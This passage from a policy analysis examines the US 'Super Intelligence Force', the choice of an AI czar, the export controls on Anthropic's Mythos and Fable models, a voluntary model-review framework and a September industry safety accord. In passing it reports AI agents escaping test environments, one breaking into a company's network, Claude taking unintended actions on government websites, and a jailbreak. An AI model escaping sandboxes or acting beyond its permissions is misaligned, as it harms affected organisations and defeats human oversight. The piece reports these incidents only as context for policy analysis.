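The other arguments against Bessent apply to Clayton too. Clayton kept his intelligence post, so he also has two demanding jobs, and he took the second during the war with Iran. If Trump had thought a czar needed to be free of other duties, he would not have chosen either man. Clayton is also not neutral in every dispute, because he now oversees the intelligence agencies, which in May wanted to take over the evaluation of AI models from the Commerce Department. But he has the advantage of arriving after that argument, whereas Bessent had his own disputes with Lutnick and Sean Cairncross.

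### Technical knowledge, money and staff

One objection to Clayton is that he is a lawyer with no known expertise in AI, though he does have some technical background. Kozlov (2026), in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reports that Clayton earned an engineering degree at the University of Pennsylvania, studied economics at Cambridge and returned to Pennsylvania for a law degree. But he was born in 1966, so he finished his engineering degree long before modern AI existed, and he spent most of his career at a law firm.

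Michael, Kupor and Ferguson also trained as lawyers, and none of them is an AI researcher. A chair could still rely on Michael, who oversees the Pentagon's research, and Kupor, who spent years in Silicon Valley. But like Bessent, all three would have to decide whose experts to believe in a dispute such as the one over Fable in June.

Stan makes a different objection, that the Force has no budget, no statutory authority and "no place in government". A defender could say it doesn't need a budget because its leaders run agencies with their own money and staff. Those resources are enough for a task force that holds meetings and commissions a report. The lack of a budget would be a more serious problem if the Force had to test models or check a company's account of an incident, because it would have to borrow staff from agencies with other priorities.

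### Ferguson's investigation

Ferguson's two roles are difficult to combine. As FTC chairman, he opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates what advanced models can do, over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments. As a vice chair of the Force, he helps coordinate the government's relations with AI companies, and he was present when OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord. In early October, Stan wrote that the FTC was expected to send formal demands within weeks.

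If an agent at Anthropic got out of its test environment and into a hospital's network, the Force would want to know immediately, in as much detail as possible, so that it could warn other hospitals. But Anthropic's lawyers would know that Ferguson is already investigating the company over similar incidents. They might advise its engineers to report only what they must, and to wait until they had checked every word.

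The conflict could also favour the companies. An official who needs OpenAI's cooperation for the accord might be slower to bring a case against it, or OpenAI might expect him to be. Nobody has shown that Ferguson has treated any company unfairly, but the conflict is a risk even if he never does.

The accord requires companies to hire outside auditors, and few organisations have METR's experience of evaluating advanced models. But a company might hesitate to hire METR while one of the Force's leaders is investigating it.

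Ferguson does not appear to have replied publicly to this objection. The best defence may be that he knows more about the incidents than his colleagues do, and that a group with no enforcement powers benefits from a member whom companies take seriously. The Force also gave its most sensitive tasks to others. Clayton and Cairncross run the working group on the accord, and Michael is building the system through which companies will report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This reduces the problem, although Michael comes from the department that had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Ferguson could also simply stay out of any discussion of OpenAI, Anthropic or METR, but he attended the Force's meeting with the companies in December.

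### What the Force had done by early December

On 9 October, before the Force's first official meeting, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on outside websites, including some belonging to the US government. In one case, a test model submitted visa applications. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported that the White House responded by requiring AI companies to report such incidents. IANS (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, described the response as a directive to companies to secure their systems.

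The Force's four leaders then warned the industry that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). This was a stern message from a group whose charter requires it to prevent overregulation. They did not say in that sentence what would happen to a company that ignored them.

At the meeting on 15 October, the Force did mostly preparatory work. Clayton told CNBC the next day that it had set up protocols, a risk study and committees, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). According to a White House account, which Stan takes from Bloomberg, the members did not discuss new laws or rules. Kupor had told Curi that he would begin by asking the energy, manufacturing, security and financial services industries for their views.

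The Force assigned the study to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and what Gold reports as "model control and accountability". The last topic could include the fear that people will lose control of AI.

However, if the Force is serious about preventing regulatory capture, the council is a questionable choice to ask how risky AI is. Sacks co-chairs it, and two of its members, Zuckerberg and Huang, run AI companies that signed the accord. They do know the technology well, and the council may take evidence from critics.

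The next well-documented meeting came seven weeks later, on Thursday, 3 December. Clayton, the three vice chairs and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, met representatives of the six companies that had signed the accord. The accord had contained no dates, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones that the companies now accepted:

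- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the controls should prevent models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways, which is roughly what happened at Anthropic. The companies must also produce roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity.

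Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That seems right, since anyone can now check in January whether a company has named an auditor. But a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before the auditor had examined any models, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The pledges also remain voluntary, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are supposed to monitor.

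Faisal also reports that the Force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This could save time on routine matters. It would be less suitable for urgent incidents, if it applies to them, because a company might not want to describe an embarrassing failure through a body it shares with its rivals.

After the meeting, the Force and the six companies said jointly that recent advances in AI did not pose an immediate, widespread threat to existing cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The statement followed speculation about an unspecified breakthrough that could defeat older encryption. It is somewhat reassuring, but the words "immediate" and "widespread" do not rule out a narrower threat or one that is a year away. The press accounts do not mention any published analysis behind the statement.

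Little else about the Force is public. It does not appear to have published a staff list, meeting minutes or any findings, and there are few reports of what it did between mid-October and December, though its committees may have been working in private. The Force had 71 days left to finish the risk report when it met the companies on 3 December.

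## How much power an AI czar has

Becoming czar gave Clayton no new legal power over AI companies or other departments, and it would have given Bessent none either. Each man's legal powers came from his Senate-confirmed post. The choice between them still mattered because it determined which department's powers came with the job and who would try to persuade Trump on matters outside those powers.

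### What a president can create alone

The Constitution's Appointments Clause limits what a president can do by naming a czar. "Officers of the United States" must hold posts that Congress has established by law, and the most senior of them need Senate confirmation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026), the Supreme Court counts someone as an officer if they hold a "continuing" position established by law and exercise "significant authority". Such authority is roughly the power to bind other people, for instance by ordering a company to withdraw a product. A president has much more freedom in choosing advisers, because their advice binds nobody.

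An older study, the Congressional Research Service's *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors* (2014), compares three czars with very different powers:

- The drug czar heads an office that Congress set up, needs Senate confirmation, hires staff, can move money between agencies and certifies whether their drug budgets are adequate.
- Obama's urban affairs director ran an office that Obama had created by executive order. The director could coordinate departments and had the president's ear, but could not give anyone a legally binding order.
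- The "pay czar" worked under the Treasury secretary after the 2008 financial crisis and made binding decisions about executives' pay at companies that had taken large bailouts.

The AI czar most resembles the urban affairs director. The pay czar is a weaker comparison, even though he worked at the Treasury, as Bessent does. He could make binding decisions only because Congress had passed a bailout law and the Treasury secretary had delegated to him some of the powers it granted. No law gives the Treasury secretary similar powers over AI models.

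Presidents' lawyers have defended czars by stressing that czars have little power. In 2009 Greg Craig, Obama's White House counsel, argued that the White House czars were not officers because they had no "independent authority", according to Point of Order's *More on White House Czars and the Appointments Clause* (2009). By the same reasoning, Clayton can't have independent authority either. When the Super Intelligence Force warned companies in October that it would not tolerate late incident reports, it could not itself fine a company for reporting late. Ferguson would have had to find a way to use the FTC's powers, or Lutnick those of the Commerce Department.

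Trump's comparison with the Space Force is misleading. Congress established the Space Force by law and funds it, so a later president can't abolish it with an order, whereas Trump or his successor could dissolve the Super Intelligence Force that way.

Congress can also defund czars it dislikes. A spending law of January 2014 barred the government from paying for several of Obama's czars, including those for climate and urban affairs. His budget office had objected to similar wording earlier, arguing that a president is entitled to advice from his own staff. This would work badly against Clayton or Bessent, who are paid for jobs that Congress created.

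### Who controls the main levers

| Lever | Who controls it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The commerce secretary, through the Bureau of Industry and Security | Require a licence, with criminal and civil penalties |
| Model testing | Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation; the National Security Agency (NSA) for classified tests of hacking ability | Test models and advise other officials |
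| Voluntary review framework | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA designed it; Commerce manages reviews | Examine a model early if the developer agrees |
| Consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission | Investigate and sue over unfair or deceptive conduct |
| Intelligence | The director of national intelligence, with agencies in several departments | Find out what foreign governments and laboratories are doing |
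| Financial regulation | The Fed, the SEC and other regulators; the Treasury secretary chairs a council of them | Make banks improve their defences and listed companies disclose risks |

Clayton runs only one of these. Bessent would have had a share in two, the review framework and financial regulation. Lutnick has the strongest, export controls, although he does not appear to belong to the Force. But Trump can tell Lutnick what to do and dismiss him if he refuses, so a czar who has persuaded Trump can get export controls imposed or lifted. The Fed is the clearest exception, because Congress deliberately made it hard for a president to direct.

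### The voluntary review framework

The June executive order gave no single official responsibility for reviewing new models. The White House told the Treasury secretary, the NSA and CISA to design the review system after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios and the Commerce Department's standards agency. The NSA's director decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and later to the public.

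The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon could fall outside the framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer might also decline to take part, or that 30 days might be too short to find a danger.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing requirement for new models. The clause stops officials from using the framework as legal authority for licensing. It is narrower than the promise some critics say Trump soon broke, because section 5 preserves whatever powers departments already had under other laws, one of which Lutnick used ten days later.

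### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The restriction even covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

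Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, with which the Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security, an online law journal, notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Applying one to a chatbot was new. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But people who use Fable receive only its answers, not the model itself.

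Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says this is hard to reconcile with Commerce's past advice. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that were still on its website, the department had said that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. One of the two legal provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, yet his letter applied to Canadians too.

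Commerce could reply that access might eventually give away the technology, because a rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument but does not accept it. Engineers can similarly reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, but the export rules do not treat the finished program as source code. Mayer Brown is more sympathetic on the facts, since Mythos's reported abilities gave officials some reason to fear that foreign intelligence services would want it.

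Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports, and they returned the next day. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued a week earlier, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Now that Lutnick has lifted the controls, the court may have little to decide. If so, the department could claim the same authority again.

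### What a czar could have changed

A czar would have had no formal chance to object to Lutnick's letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications but do not have to approve an is-informed letter. A czar who disagreed would have had to learn of the plan in time and persuade Lutnick or Trump, probably within a day.

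If he had managed that, he could most usefully have asked whether Anthropic could tell which of its users were foreign. It could not, so an order about foreigners was in practice an order to shut down the models. A czar might have suggested giving the company a few days to block the jailbreak, or leaving Mythos available to organisations using it to defend their networks. Lutnick arrived at something like the second idea two weeks later. But officials thought the danger was urgent and said Anthropic had not taken it seriously, so they might well have refused to wait.

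The title probably would not have made much difference. Bessent was about as close to being czar in June as anyone, and Amazon's chief executive had told him about the jailbreak the day before the letter. Either Bessent agreed with what Lutnick did, or he failed to stop it. A formal title would have helped him only in the second case, and only if Trump had preferred his judgment to Lutnick's.

Bessent's own department, the Treasury, runs economic sanctions and already uses them to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But the Harvard Law Review essay finds that sanctions law would have been an even weaker basis than export law for the order against Anthropic, partly because Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers.

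### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI's next release suggested that other companies had learned from what happened to Fable. On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July.

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the framework had become voluntary "in name only". His October 2026 article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, mainly criticizes the secrecy around the framework. The administration had reportedly finished it in early August but had still not published it. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped a company from sharing a model with a friendly foreign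 government.

The idea also has support on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and presented the action against Fable as proof. That overstates the order's role, since Lutnick relied on export law and could have sent the same letter without it.

Kessler's answer to Ami Bera, a California Democrat, is better evidence. Bera asked how the government could make the next company come forward, and Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. It is hard to call the process voluntary when an official who can take a product off the market has told companies what might happen if they don't volunteer.

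But "licensing" also makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it was. Applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, expect an answer by some date and appeal if they lose, but AI companies had no public criteria. Conner worries that a president could favour his friends under such a system, for instance by giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. He offers this as a hypothetical, and there is no evidence that it has happened, although without published rules it would be difficult for outsiders to find out.

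### The September accord

The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which companies signed at the White House on 29 September, is much weaker than Lutnick's letter. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump signed it alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX.

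The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They also promised to give the responsible staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. Outside auditors and a committee of each company's board are to review these controls. Stan notes that the accord contained no penalties or timeline. Trump called it "morally binding".

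The promises could still gain some legal force. The FTC can treat a company's broken public promises to its customers as deception, so a developer that advertised independent audits but never held any might face a case. But Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

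Rugaber and colleagues found that the companies were already doing, or had already committed to, some of what they promised. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the government should put "so much faith in self-policing". Zuckerberg defended the accord as only a start, and its text says that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump signed the accord on the same day he rejected calls for "guardrails".

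### Whether existing law is enough

Trump and Sacks both argued in September that the government could deal with AI's dangers under existing laws. Events in June partly support this, since Lutnick took two of the world's most advanced models off the market in an evening without a new statute.

However, he had to use a law about foreigners, and the danger that officials described had little to do with citizenship. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it could have obeyed the letter in full and still kept Fable available to every American, including any criminal who knew about the jailbreak. The law suited the problem well only because Anthropic could not make that check.

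Criminal law has a different gap. The June order told the attorney general to give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into computers. It is much less clear who has committed a crime when an AI agent escapes a test and breaks into a company's network without being told to. The plaintiffs in a California class action over one such break-in, by an OpenAI system at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that the agent's autonomy is no defence under state law. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it was uncertain which laws would apply to harm caused by its products. Courts may eventually settle the question, but only after harm has occurred, and existing law gives no one a clear duty to check a model beforehand.

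### Whether a coordinator would help

The case for a czar is that the agencies keep getting in each other's way. Bessent and Cairncross fell out over the response to Mythos, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to evaluate models, and Lutnick could, without consulting other departments, disable a product they wanted to use. Trump could fix the last problem without Congress by ordering the commerce secretary to consult the czar before sending any is-informed letter about an AI model. He does not appear to have done so, though such an order might not be public.

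The Congressional Research Service quotes one scholar who thinks czars "generally fail" at the problems presidents give them, because they make it unclear who is in charge and demoralise the officials who still have to do the work. Another, writing about the Eisenhower White House, thinks they sometimes succeed, though often while being "a pain in the side to the Cabinet". The problem of having too many coordinators dates back to at least 1942, when a newspaper cartoon showed Franklin Roosevelt's czars for prices, production and ships squeezed onto one throne, wondering where the new economic czar would sit.

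AI policy already had a similar number of officials involved. Cairncross had a statutory job coordinating cyber policy, but Bessent still took over much of the response to Mythos. In May, two months after giving up the title of czar, Sacks helped to stop an executive order. He could call Trump directly, which mattered more than Cairncross's legal authority. A coordinator can help if the president consistently backs him, but the president could give the same backing to someone without the title.

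### What only Congress could do

The third position is that oversight will have real force only when Congress writes it into law. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat argued this three days after Trump signed the June order, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). She thought the order contained the beginnings of a workable system but should not have left it voluntary. Anthropic also wanted a statute. On the day it lost Fable, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

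Several members of Congress have objected to how Commerce acted. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was making major policy in private letters to single companies. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington state Democrat, raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. On 18 June, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, questioned what looked like a significant new use of export law. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked Kessler whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

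The bills before them would do quite different things:

- The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are early attempts to deal with the most advanced models and the government's power to restrict them.
- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before companies deploy them.
- A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency and security testing for frontier models.
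- The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce control remote access to technology that already falls under the export rules.

The last of these is awkward for Lutnick, because Congress would hardly need to grant a power he already had. It would also make the June approach easier to repeat but no fairer. Conner wants a broader law that would let the executive restrict a model temporarily if it disclosed the restriction and a court could review it. Officials could still have taken Fable offline on 12 June under such a law, but they would have had to explain why, and Anthropic could have challenged the decision under rules written for the purpose.

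Even a statute would not give the government technical staff unless Congress also funded them. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have left only a narrow path to federal regulation of open-weight models. A law might therefore restrict Anthropic and OpenAI much more than a developer who releases the weights of a similar model.

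Congress should decide who may block a model and on what grounds, but it shows little sign of doing so. It had passed no broad law on AI by the time Trump named Clayton. Trump opposes federal legislation and could veto a bill, which would then need two-thirds of both chambers to become law. After the companies signed the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was "elusive".
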